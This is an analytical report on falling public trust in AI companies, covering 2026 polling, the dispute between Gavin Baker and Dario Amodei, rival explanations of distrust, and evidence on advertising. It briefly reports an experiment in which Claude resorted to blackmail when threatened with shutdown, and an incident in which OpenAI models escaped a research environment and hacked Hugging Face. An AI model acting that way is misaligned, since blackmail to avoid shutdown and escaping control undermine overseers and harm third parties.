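# Public Distrust of AI Companies: Whether Conduct or Messaging Rebuilds It

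## The fall in public trust and the dispute over how to answer it

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) include OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes a rival called Claude. The public uses AI more than before but thinks worse of it. About half of American adults are now more concerned than excited about AI, and most Britons have a negative opinion of the firms that build it. In the United States, opposition has also spread to data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

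People in the industry agree that the fall in public trust is a problem but disagree about how to fix it. Some investors and communications specialists think the companies have argued their case badly and should make a more hopeful one. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, think the public has heard enough promises and will change its mind only when it sees results. Trust here means being willing to rely on a company's word or judgement without being able to check it. Outsiders can check very little of what goes on inside an AI company, so the public has to take a lot on trust or refuse to.

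### How opinion has moved

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked people since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026) reported the latest answers in August, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Pew had surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table gives percentages of all adults, then the "more concerned" share in two age groups.

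| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly the whole rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new. Since 2023 the national total has barely moved, but concern has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Enthusiasm has not generally recovered in the older group, where only 8% are more excited than concerned.

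Expectations about AI's effect on jobs have worsened more recently. In 2024, 64% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. In 2026, 71% said so. The share rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

Other pollsters word the question differently, and their numbers look different. NBC News (2026) commissioned interviews with 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Voters rated their feelings towards a list of people, places and institutions, and 26% were positive about AI, 27% neutral and 46% negative. When the same voters were asked whether AI's benefits or risks were greater, with no middle answer offered, 57% chose the risks and 34% the benefits.

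That rating put AI at minus 20, close to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations (minus 18), and the Democratic Party (minus 22). The comparison is a bit misleading because almost everyone had made up their mind about the immigration agency. Views of it were 47% very negative and just 6% neutral, while views of AI were 22% very negative and more than a quarter neutral. A fair amount of American opinion on AI still looks unsettled, so it may be possible to change it through persuasion or other means.

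Voters' answers about AI depend on the topic of the question as well as its wording. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll that asked voters whether AI mostly helps or hurts various parts of life. On privacy, 63% said it hurts and 13% said it helps. On job creation, 56% said it hurts and 21% said it helps, and on the national economy the figures were 42% and 27%. On people's daily lives, "hurts" led by only 5 points.

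British pollsters have asked more directly about the companies. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

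### Worry, trust and use

People who discuss a "trust problem" often conflate four things that can change independently: worry about AI, trust in its output, trust in the companies that make it, and how much people use it.

The Pew, NBC and Fox questions measure worry about the technology or general feeling towards it, and people can worry without distrusting anyone. Amodei has warned of heavy losses of white-collar jobs, and someone who believes him has good reason to be more concerned than excited. That person is worried because they believed what a company told them. A campaign that reduced their worry might do so by making them doubt Amodei's warning.

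Trust in the output means believing that a chatbot's answers are reliable. Fortune (2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. People who answer this way are probably judging AI as a tool that gets things right some of the time. In Britain, 38% of respondents to an AI survey by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours faster adoption, said lack of trust in AI content was a barrier to using it. No other barrier was named more often. A company could fix much of this distrust by making its product more accurate, but the public might still not believe what it says about safety.

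The dispute is about trust in AI companies, which pollsters measure less often than other attitudes to AI. YouGov came close in September when it asked the public *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a question about whether AI companies can control their models and prevent hackers from using them to reach confidential data. But this mainly measures confidence in the companies' competence. A respondent could think a company able to control its models and still doubt that it would admit to a failure. Opinion of the industry is an even looser measure of trust, since many people dislike gambling firms and still expect them to pay out on a winning bet. Still, the surveys that Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) gathers from both sides of the Atlantic suggest that people distrust the executives promoting AI as well as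 the technology.

Use of AI has not fallen with trust. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters had used a platform such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini in the previous two or three months. The business channel CNBC found 53% in August 2025 and 48% that December, but it surveyed all adults rather than registered voters, so the size of the increase is uncertain. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half the British public uses AI every week while worrying about privacy and trust. An earlier YouGov survey in Britain found that adoption was growing without a matching rise in trust. In that survey, 20% of adults said their trust in AI had increased over the past year, 24% said it had decreased, and half reported no change.

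AI companies may not be able to rebuild trust simply by waiting for more people to use their products. The Tony Blair Institute found that 26% of weekly users regarded AI as a risk to society, against 56% of non-users, and described a cycle in which trust leads to use and use leads to more trust. But this gap comes from comparing different people at one moment, and people who were relaxed about AI to begin with were presumably quicker to take it up. Pew's surveys of young Americans also give reason to doubt that familiarity builds trust. Most young Americans say they use chatbots, yet they are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as that chatbots help it, and their concern about AI has risen faster than that of any other age group.

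### The exchange of August 2026

The argument over the remedy became public in August 2026, starting with a rumour about Anthropic. Gavin Baker, managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides Management (Benzinga, *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*), said on the technology podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense", and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called it "completely false".

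Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, then turned to what he considered the larger issue. He wrote on the social network X that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. He argued that Amodei's warnings about AI had helped turn the public against it, and that public opposition to data centres was now making business harder for AI companies and putting American leadership in the technology at risk. In his view, the warnings had not even won Amodei the regulation he wanted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist* quotes Baker's conclusion that Amodei had "lost the argument" and should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry".

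Amodei, who seldom posts on social media, replied at length on Saturday 15 August. He began with regulation because Baker and the podcast's co-host David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, suspected him of wanting rules that only Anthropic could afford to follow. Amodei said the choice between spreading AI widely and concentrating it in a few hands through regulation was a false one. He argued that fair institutions can also disperse power, and compared them to courts, which protect the vulnerable better than mob justice does. He added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. He cited SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

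In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Amodei accepted that public opinion of AI is poor and considered this a serious problem, but denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote. He argued that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In his account, which is one of several competing explanations, this distrust goes back decades and AI is the latest case. He therefore thought that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would fail, and that most people now find it deceptive to hear that AI will cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their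 big promises.

Amodei also rejected the description of himself as a pessimist. He said his messaging had been about equally balanced between risks and benefits, and pointed to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about how much good AI might do. He complained that social media clips picked out the gloomy parts. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he ended the post by saying Anthropic was doing more in biology and medicine and could see "early glimmers" of results. Until there were real accomplishments, he would avoid empty promises and talk honestly about risks. He thought this was right in itself and, for public credibility, "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" leaving the risks out.

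The replies did not settle much. Sacks pointed out that Amodei had never directly addressed the remark that started the argument, and he attacked the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, also records objections from the other direction, including an OpenAI employee's remark that drug companies constantly deliver advances and remain among the least trusted.

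Baker and Amodei disagree about both whether warnings caused the fall in public trust and whether optimism would repair it. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Amodei could be right that his warnings did little harm, and a well-made positive case could still do some good. Or the warnings could have done real harm that no amount of later optimism would undo.

Both men had a stake in the dispute. Baker invests in companies for a living, and his complaint was partly that public hostility is bad for business. He also had his own argument to promote. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports that later that month he published a six-part case for data centres, which the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia helped to spread.

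Amodei had more at stake. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its backers hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion in October. By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a $1 trillion public company. It is hard to say how this financial interest influenced him. Constantin observes that the hoped-for price rested almost entirely on what the technology would do later, so admitting that the industry had not yet delivered was an odd way to attract investors. But "we have not delivered yet, and you can see early glimmers" is also a reasonable thing to tell investors who are buying on future prospects. Ma also notes that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies approached a listing. To that extent, Amodei had already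 moved towards the tone Baker wanted.

Anthropic also benefits from warnings about AI in a way its competitors do not. A commentary in Fortune complained that by tying its name to "safety", the company implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe. If so, Anthropic may win customers with the same statements that lower people's opinion of its competitors. Amodei would answer that the risks are real and that people can tell. That may well be true, but Anthropic still has a commercial interest in giving the warnings.

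### Conduct, messaging and evidence

To avoid favouring either man, this section defines the two remedies as follows. Messaging is any attempt to change what people believe about a company without changing what the company does. Advertising is the obvious case. Axios reported that Build American AI, an advocacy group with ties to the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future, had $50 million ready in August to defend data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Conduct is anything a company does that outsiders could in principle check, such as paying a cost, accepting a limit, publishing a record or delivering a benefit like a cancer treatment that works. Amodei's post on X was messaging, and so is his policy of speaking frankly about risks, however sincere he is.

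Many acts are both conduct and messaging. On 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, announced a $1 billion fund for communities that host data centres in a 6,500-word essay. Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026) reasonably treated this as an effort to charm the public. The fund was only a promise when he announced it, but if the money arrives, residents will be able to count it, and it will be worth the same to them whether or not anyone read the essay.

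Published safety information is harder to classify as conduct or messaging. In July some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then said that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks and added new controls. The pause was conduct, but the public could judge it only because OpenAI announced it, which was messaging. The classification depends on how much of the information an outsider could prove false. A report counts mostly as conduct if it gives results of tests that others can repeat, and as messaging if it consists of assurances.

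Experiments could provide the strongest support for Baker's side. Researchers could show a random half of a sample the positive case for an AI company and the other half something unrelated, then test whether the first half became more willing to rely on the company's word. The effect would need to last some weeks and survive a reply from critics, since real audiences hear both sides. Outside the laboratory, opinion or votes would have to improve more where a campaign ran than in similar places where it did not. Evidence that campaigns had no effect, or made people trust the company less, would support Amodei.

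To show that conduct rebuilds trust, trust would have to rise after an act that outsiders could check, and rise more than it does when a company merely promises the same thing. An example of a company that behaved well and was popular is not enough. If the theory is right, towns that got enforceable terms from a developer should be less hostile than towns that got friendly letters. Finding that companies with better records were no more trusted than others, even among people who knew the records, would seriously weaken the theory. One complication supports Baker: the public learns about conduct from news reports and company statements, so a good act earns no trust unless someone publicizes it.

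Sales and user numbers alone cannot show whether conduct or messaging rebuilds trust, because people evidently use products from companies they distrust. General polls about AI are also weak evidence, because none of the surveys above tracked opinion of one company before and after it took a specific action.

Amodei's own prediction about the effect of curing cancer with AI has no deadline, and it can hardly be proved wrong until there is a cure and a pollster asks people about it. Researchers can now test his smaller claim, that candour about risks does not reduce a company's credibility, by giving some people a frank account and others an upbeat one. The same experiment would test Baker's charge that the warnings did the damage, provided that the researchers ask about worry and trust separately. They need to separate the two because a warning could easily leave people more afraid of AI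 and more inclined to believe the company that gave it.

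## Why people distrust AI companies: three explanations

Whether new messaging or new conduct will rebuild trust depends on what damaged it. People who argue about the cause mostly give one of three explanations: AI executives frightened the public by talking about danger, people are reacting to harms they see or expect, or AI companies inherited the public's existing suspicion of corporations, governments and earlier technology firms.

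All three explanations could be partly right, but they predict different things about who should distrust AI and what those people should complain about. Researchers have tested several of these predictions, though mostly by asking about AI in general rather than the companies that make it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, 42% believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they did. The survey came from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk and employs two of the paper's authors.

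### Warnings from the industry

Gavin Baker's charge that Dario Amodei's warnings helped turn the public against AI has support inside the industry. In April, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said such ideas "do have consequences". Fortune (2026), which reported his remarks, added that grand statements about AI's effect on labour may also help justify the valuations of some AI companies.

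Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who runs the training company DeepLearning.AI, makes this argument more fully in his letter *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*. He thinks hype about AI's dangers has done real damage to trust, and says a significant part of the public took it literally. He believes much of it came from leading AI companies that wanted to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for example by comparing it to nuclear weapons. He also suspects they hoped to frighten governments into passing laws that would hamper competitors such as open-source developers.

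Ng also blames journalists. *60 Minutes* covered an Anthropic experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. Ng objected that skilled researchers had worked hard to get the model to do this, but viewers came away thinking it had happened naturally. The general worry behind the broadcast looks less far-fetched now than when Ng wrote, because OpenAI's models have since hacked Hugging Face.

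Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, makes the case from history, citing the historian Richard Popp's finding that airlines were following unwritten advertising rules by the 1930s. Their advertisements avoided showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, by running a campaign insisting that it was safe. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to the aviation security expert Glen Winn, that disaster finally persuaded the whole industry to drop the word "safe".

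Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating the mistake. Its television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" opened on a burning house, then showed a crowd being scanned by facial recognition, a person sleeping in the street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked "Can AI be trusted?" OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had thought it was satire.

The airline comparison is weaker than it looks. The unwritten rules are evidence of what airline advertisers believed about passengers, not that those beliefs were right. Pan Am offered reassurance that a bombing then proved false, so its case is at least as much a reason to avoid upbeat messaging as to avoid candour. Airlines also kept talking about safety in legally required preflight briefings. And passengers could see that planes nearly always landed, while AI companies have no such record to rely on.

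Gioino's narrower point about audiences is more convincing. Engineers, investors and corporate buyers may take talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence, while everyone else remembers the tombstones. But Altman is a competitor, and Gioino cites no measurement of what ordinary viewers took from the advertisement.

Experiments are better evidence, and they give Baker some support. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about threats to humanity raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause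 a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on worries about present harms, which participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause. The experiments did not test whether the headlines reduced trust in AI companies.

Before ChatGPT's release, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested much briefer messages. Support for developing AI was 58% among Americans who read no message, 59% among those who read a sentence about AI solving many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity.

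A message about a specific harm had a larger effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about AI saving energy and others a text about AI using as much electricity as whole countries. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points and the negative text lowered it by about 29. The negative text also lowered their expectations of what AI would do to humanity by about 10 points. The positive text had no effect on those expectations, though this may be because it dealt mainly with energy efficiency in buildings while the negative text dealt with AI as a whole.

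If bad news about AI generally spreads further than good news, Baker is right that a gloomy remark from an industry leader does more harm than a cheerful one does good. But the message that did harm in this experiment described electricity use, which newspapers would report whatever Amodei said.

Experiments like these probably understate the effect of years of warnings, because participants read for only a minute or two. By 2024 the control group had also been hearing about AI catastrophe for more than a year, so the experiments measured only the effect of hearing the warnings again. A panel survey, which follows the same people over time, partly avoids these problems. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* matched repeated surveys of Dutch adults to the news coverage of ChatGPT they were likely to have seen, and found that exposure to the news did not change their view of ChatGPT's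 effect on society. Dutch coverage was not especially alarmist, however, so this is weak evidence about the effect of alarmist coverage.

If predictions of catastrophe drove the backlash, catastrophe should also rank high among people's complaints. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18 and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Jobs ranked first and children second. Extinction ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. The result is easier to believe because it is awkward for people who worry about extinction.

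In July and August 2026 the focus-group firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the case for safety rules that worked with both groups. It began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moved to the Hugging Face hack, and only then to catastrophe. Warnings of disaster seem to be most persuasive to people who already have a complaint.

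None of this shows whether the warnings are accurate. A true warning can lower people's opinion of AI because they believe it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment can't show whether participants' views became more or less accurate. Ng objects mainly to exaggeration, while Baker objects to the effect on the public and on business, and the two complaints call for different responses. A company that has exaggerated should correct itself, but one whose warning is accurate and unpopular has a harder choice. Silence would improve its polling only by leaving people less informed, and an accident could quickly undo the gain.

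If warnings are the main cause of distrust, the remedy is to change the messaging, which is easy to do. But Ng calls for more than new messaging. His first recommendation is to make sure that AI benefits everyone, partly through training, which his own company provides.

### Costs that people see or expect

Predictions about jobs fit both the first and second explanations. An executive who says AI will replace half of all office workers is warning the workers and making a sales pitch to their employers. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, an opinion column, describes a private event this year where a speaker predicted that AI would eliminate up to half of the global workforce within ten years. Senior managers in the audience applauded. Someone who distrusts AI companies after hearing that story has understood the plan, so a gentler tone would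 do little to reassure them.

Ng similarly argues that general audiences often hear "productivity" as "my boss will make more money" or as layoffs. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans who rated AI's benefits to society as high to give their main reason. Efficiency, the benefit that worries employees, was the most common answer at 41%, compared with 13% for health, medicine and science and 3% for economic gains or filling labour shortages.

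If AI's harms cause the distrust, people's complaints should be specific, and the groups with the most to lose should be the most hostile. The complaints are specific. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in a survey of 37 countries, so these concerns are not limited to the United States.

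OpenAI's launch video for GPT-6 Astra showed the model working in Blender, a free program for 3D art. The video was meant to impress artists and game developers, but they turned against the company within 48 hours. Pachal (2026), in *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse*, reports that one artist said she felt disgust at seeing her community's work in an OpenAI promotion.

Electricity is the most visible cost. Pachal writes that data centres accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, when retail bills rose by about 6.9%. A May 2026 Gallup survey cited by Platformer found 71% of Americans opposed to a data centre in their area and 53% opposed to a nuclear power plant.

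Comparisons between groups fit the costs explanation fairly well. Women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average in the Seismic Foundation's survey. The pattern was already visible nearly four years before ChatGPT was released. Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) reported a survey in which 41% of adults supported developing AI, and the doubters included many women, low earners and people without a college education. Axios noted that these were also the people AI was most likely to hurt.

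One result doesn't fit. For *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. They expected people who thought AI would replace their own job to trust it less, but found no clear relationship in Britain. In Japan, these people trusted AI slightly more, perhaps because the country is short of workers.

So distrust may depend more on harm to other people than on harm to oneself. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. Trippenbach and colleagues report from focus groups that people care a great deal about jobs but tend to see retraining as their own responsibility. A worker may expect to lose out without blaming OpenAI, yet be furious about what a chatbot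 said to a child.

Companies can address this distrust mostly through conduct, by reducing the burdens they impose, compensating people for them or sharing the gains. Messaging can help where people have the facts wrong. Pachal says critics often overstate how much water data centres use. Meta's facility in El Paso draws about 400,000 gallons a day from a system that moves 110 million, less than half a percent.

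He doubts that corrections like this will win the argument, and he cites a Bentley-Gallup survey in which the share of Americans calling themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in July 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Pachal concludes that better products make the backlash worse. The figures don't prove this, because two national totals can rise together for unrelated reasons and people were rating their own knowledge. But they are evidence against the hope that people will view AI more favorably once they know more about it.

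### An older distrust

Amodei attributes distrust of AI companies to a general distrust of institutions that is decades older than the current AI industry. If this is right, we would expect people who distrust institutions to distrust AI too, even if they have never lost anything to it.

Trust has declined over the long term, at least in politics. Pickering and colleagues cite a global analysis which found that trust in representative institutions had fallen in many democracies over recent decades, and that Britain was among the countries where trust in government fell sharply. Their own survey found, as expected, that people in both Britain and Japan who had more trust in the government, in university scientists or in other people also had more trust in AI, after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education and politics.

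The link is modest, though. In Britain, one extra point of trust in government on a seven-point scale went with about a tenth of a point more trust in AI, after the researchers accounted for people's hopes and fears about the technology. An extra point of optimism about AI went with an increase more than three times as large. That comparison is a little unfair, since optimism about AI and trust in it are nearly the same attitude. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't show that distrust of government causes distrust of AI. Some people may just be more trusting in general.

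American research supports the same conclusion. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, compared four possible influences on the AI opinions of 981 adults. Trust was the strongest predictor, ahead of how people cope with a perceived threat from AI, their media use and their knowledge. Media use ranked low, which is further weak evidence against the warnings explanation, since most people would have heard the warnings through the media.

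People can distrust some institutions and trust others. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 American survey that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, while people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. Someone can distrust OpenAI and still want officials to supervise it, so "people don't trust institutions" is too broad a description of that person's view.

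Ng quotes a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, compared with 10% and 54% in China. The gap fits the inheritance account if Chinese respondents trust their institutions more than Americans do, but some of it may come from people answering cautiously under an authoritarian government.

Britain and Japan fit this explanation less well. Pickering and colleagues found that trust in AI averaged 2.5 out of 7 in Britain and 3.4 in Japan, even though the British trusted scientists and other people more than the Japanese did. Only trust in government was, like trust in AI, lower in Britain. National differences in trust in AI must therefore have other sources as well.

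Distrust that built up over decades also can't explain a sudden jump by itself. Something must have triggered the jump, and costs are an obvious candidate. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that most people see AI as one part of a system that is making life more pressured and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. Many respondents brought up social media companies and their leaders unfavorably. Experience with earlier technology firms had already shaped what people expected, which may be part of why privacy attracted the most negative answers in the April Fox News poll.

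If distrust is mainly inherited, an AI company's statements about itself will do little to reduce it, and its good conduct may also do little, at least for a while. The natural remedy is to have someone more trusted vouch for the company, but there is little evidence so far that this works. Brodeur and colleagues attributed half of their messages to a scientist and half to a journalist, and the choice of source made almost no difference.

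### Why the dates do not settle it

All three explanations could account for the jump in American concern between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and over the following months many people watched a machine do part of their job for the first time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about the technology. Leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who already distrusted technology companies could extend that distrust to a new product.

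The turn against data centres came later. Fortune (2026) reports that three separate trackers found opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Prominent people had been giving warnings for almost three years by then, which seems to count against the idea that warnings triggered the shift. But the effect of warnings might build up slowly, and another well-publicised resignation from the industry came that February.

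A viral warning about AI may be a result of the public backlash as well as a cause of it. Fortune points out that Hinton's warning in 2023 had no backlash to build on, whereas by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted a warning of human extinction, the public was already hostile to the industry.

More detailed evidence on timing helps a little. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through all the famous warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots. In 2024, most Americans already expected AI to reduce employment. Amodei made his best-known prediction about white-collar work in 2025, so he may have added to that fear but didn't start it.

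Comparing different groups over the same years avoids much of the problem. Since 2023, Americans of every age have lived through the same product launches and warnings, yet McClain and Park found that concern rose steeply among adults under 30 and fell among people aged 50 to 64. Neither executives' warnings nor a long-standing distrust of institutions easily explains that split, unless young people hear far more of the warnings, which is possible because many circulate as short video clips. The harm people expect from AI explains it better. People under 30 have most of their working lives ahead of them, and McClain (2026) found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that they are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for them personally.

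## How persuasive messaging works and what it has achieved

A company that reduces the harm it does may gain nothing in public opinion, because hardly anyone is in a position to notice. This is a reason to use messaging even if people distrust AI companies mainly because of harm they see or expect. The case for messaging is stronger than people who dismiss it as spin tend to admit.

### The case for speaking up

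A parent whose child uses a chatbot for homework can't tell whether its maker tested it for six months or for an afternoon. If a company tests for six months and never mentions it, the parent has no reason to prefer it to a careless competitor. The testing does nothing for the company's reputation, so the company has less reason to be careful next time. On this view, publicity is part of what makes good conduct worthwhile for a company.

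A company that stays quiet also lets others describe it. *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (2026), an opinion piece by Deroy Murdock, argues that silence does not counter the backlash. Murdock finds it strange that firms spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres do so little to explain them, even though local opponents had already won 127 bans across 40 states.

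In April 2026, Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, made the most confident case for messaging. "Tech people have never been great communicators," he said in Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. He predicted that the first company to understand corporate communication properly would win, and recalled an early Google advertisement in which a father writes messages to his daughter. He thought Google and Microsoft already communicated better than the specialist AI labs.

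Axios summarises the labs' message as a warning that people must get on the AI train or be left behind. A company could drop that threat tomorrow without spending money or changing a product. But Argenti offers only an example and a prediction, and does not measure how the Google advertisement affected trust in Google.

People need messages because they can't check a company's conduct, but for the same reason they can't tell a true message from a false one. A company that tested for an afternoon can run the same advertisement as one that tested for six months. So it matters a great deal whether people punish a company when its message turns out to be wrong.

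### Three ways a message can work

The simplest way to persuade people is to tell them something they didn't know. The text about AI saving energy worked this way in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, at least for a few minutes. Information should be more persuasive when someone independent vouches for it, as inspectors do when they publish hygiene ratings for restaurants.

An advertisement can also associate a brand with a good feeling while claiming almost nothing. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) cites a field experiment on marketing consumer loans, in which uninformative features, such as a photograph of an attractive woman, affected demand. They affected even people who had borrowed from the lender before and presumably knew its loans. Google's advertisement with the father and daughter takes a similar approach.

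The third way matters most to a company that expects trouble. When something goes wrong, the public usually has little evidence of whether the company was negligent or unlucky, and people who already think well of the company are more inclined to call it bad luck. Economists call this reputation insurance, and a company has to build that goodwill before the accident. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, people who thought OpenAI was careful could see an accident that the company handled responsibly, while those who thought it was reckless could take its account as an admission of guilt.

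(Economists have a further theory, in which an expensive campaign is a signal of quality because only a company with a good product expects to earn the money back.)

### What "Beyond Petroleum" did for BP

The best evidence that advertising can protect a company's reputation is BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign. It ran from 2000 to 2008, with a green and yellow sun for a logo and advertisements about the oil company's concern for the environment. Greenpeace and others called it greenwashing from the start, but consumers surveyed in 2008 still ranked BP the greenest of the major oil companies, and a third of them considered it a green brand.

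In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, sinking the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and releasing an estimated 206 million gallons of oil. Barrage and colleagues used the disaster to study whether drivers punished BP for the spill, and whether they punished it less in places where it had advertised more.

For the first question, the researchers compared how prices changed at BP stations after the spill with how they changed at other stations over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. They needed the comparison because petrol prices move all the time. The comparison stations were all in postal areas without a BP station, since a nearby competitor might have gained BP's lost customers or cut its own prices to match. They measured the pump price minus the local wholesale price, roughly what a station earns on a gallon. The price data covered 5,526 stations.

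During the five months of the leak, this margin was 5.6 cents a gallon higher than before the spill at the comparison stations, but only 4.5 cents higher at BP stations. The spill therefore cost BP stations about 1.1 cents a gallon on average. The damage was greatest early on. In May, the first full month, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, which was up to 18% of a typical station's margin. Sales fell by 4.2% that month and were down 7.5% in June. BP's prices had largely recovered by the end of the year, but its sales had not.

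The second question is harder to answer because BP chose where to advertise. If it spent most in cities where people already liked it, people there would have forgiven it more easily even without the advertisements. The researchers therefore used differences in advertising that came from the election calendar and had nothing to do with local feelings about BP.

Political campaigns buy up advertising space and crowd out other advertisers. BP advertised much less in metropolitan areas that held more elections for mayor, governor and senator between 2000 and 2008. The law sets election dates years ahead, for reasons unrelated to BP. The researchers used only the variation in advertising that elections explained, to approximate an experiment that randomly chose which cities saw more of "Beyond Petroleum".

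An extra $3.6 million of advertising in a media market over the campaign years reduced the fall in BP's prices by 1.44 cents a gallon, nearly the whole effect of the spill. A simpler comparison that ignored elections also showed that advertising protected prices, but by much less, so the size of the effect is less certain than whether there was one.

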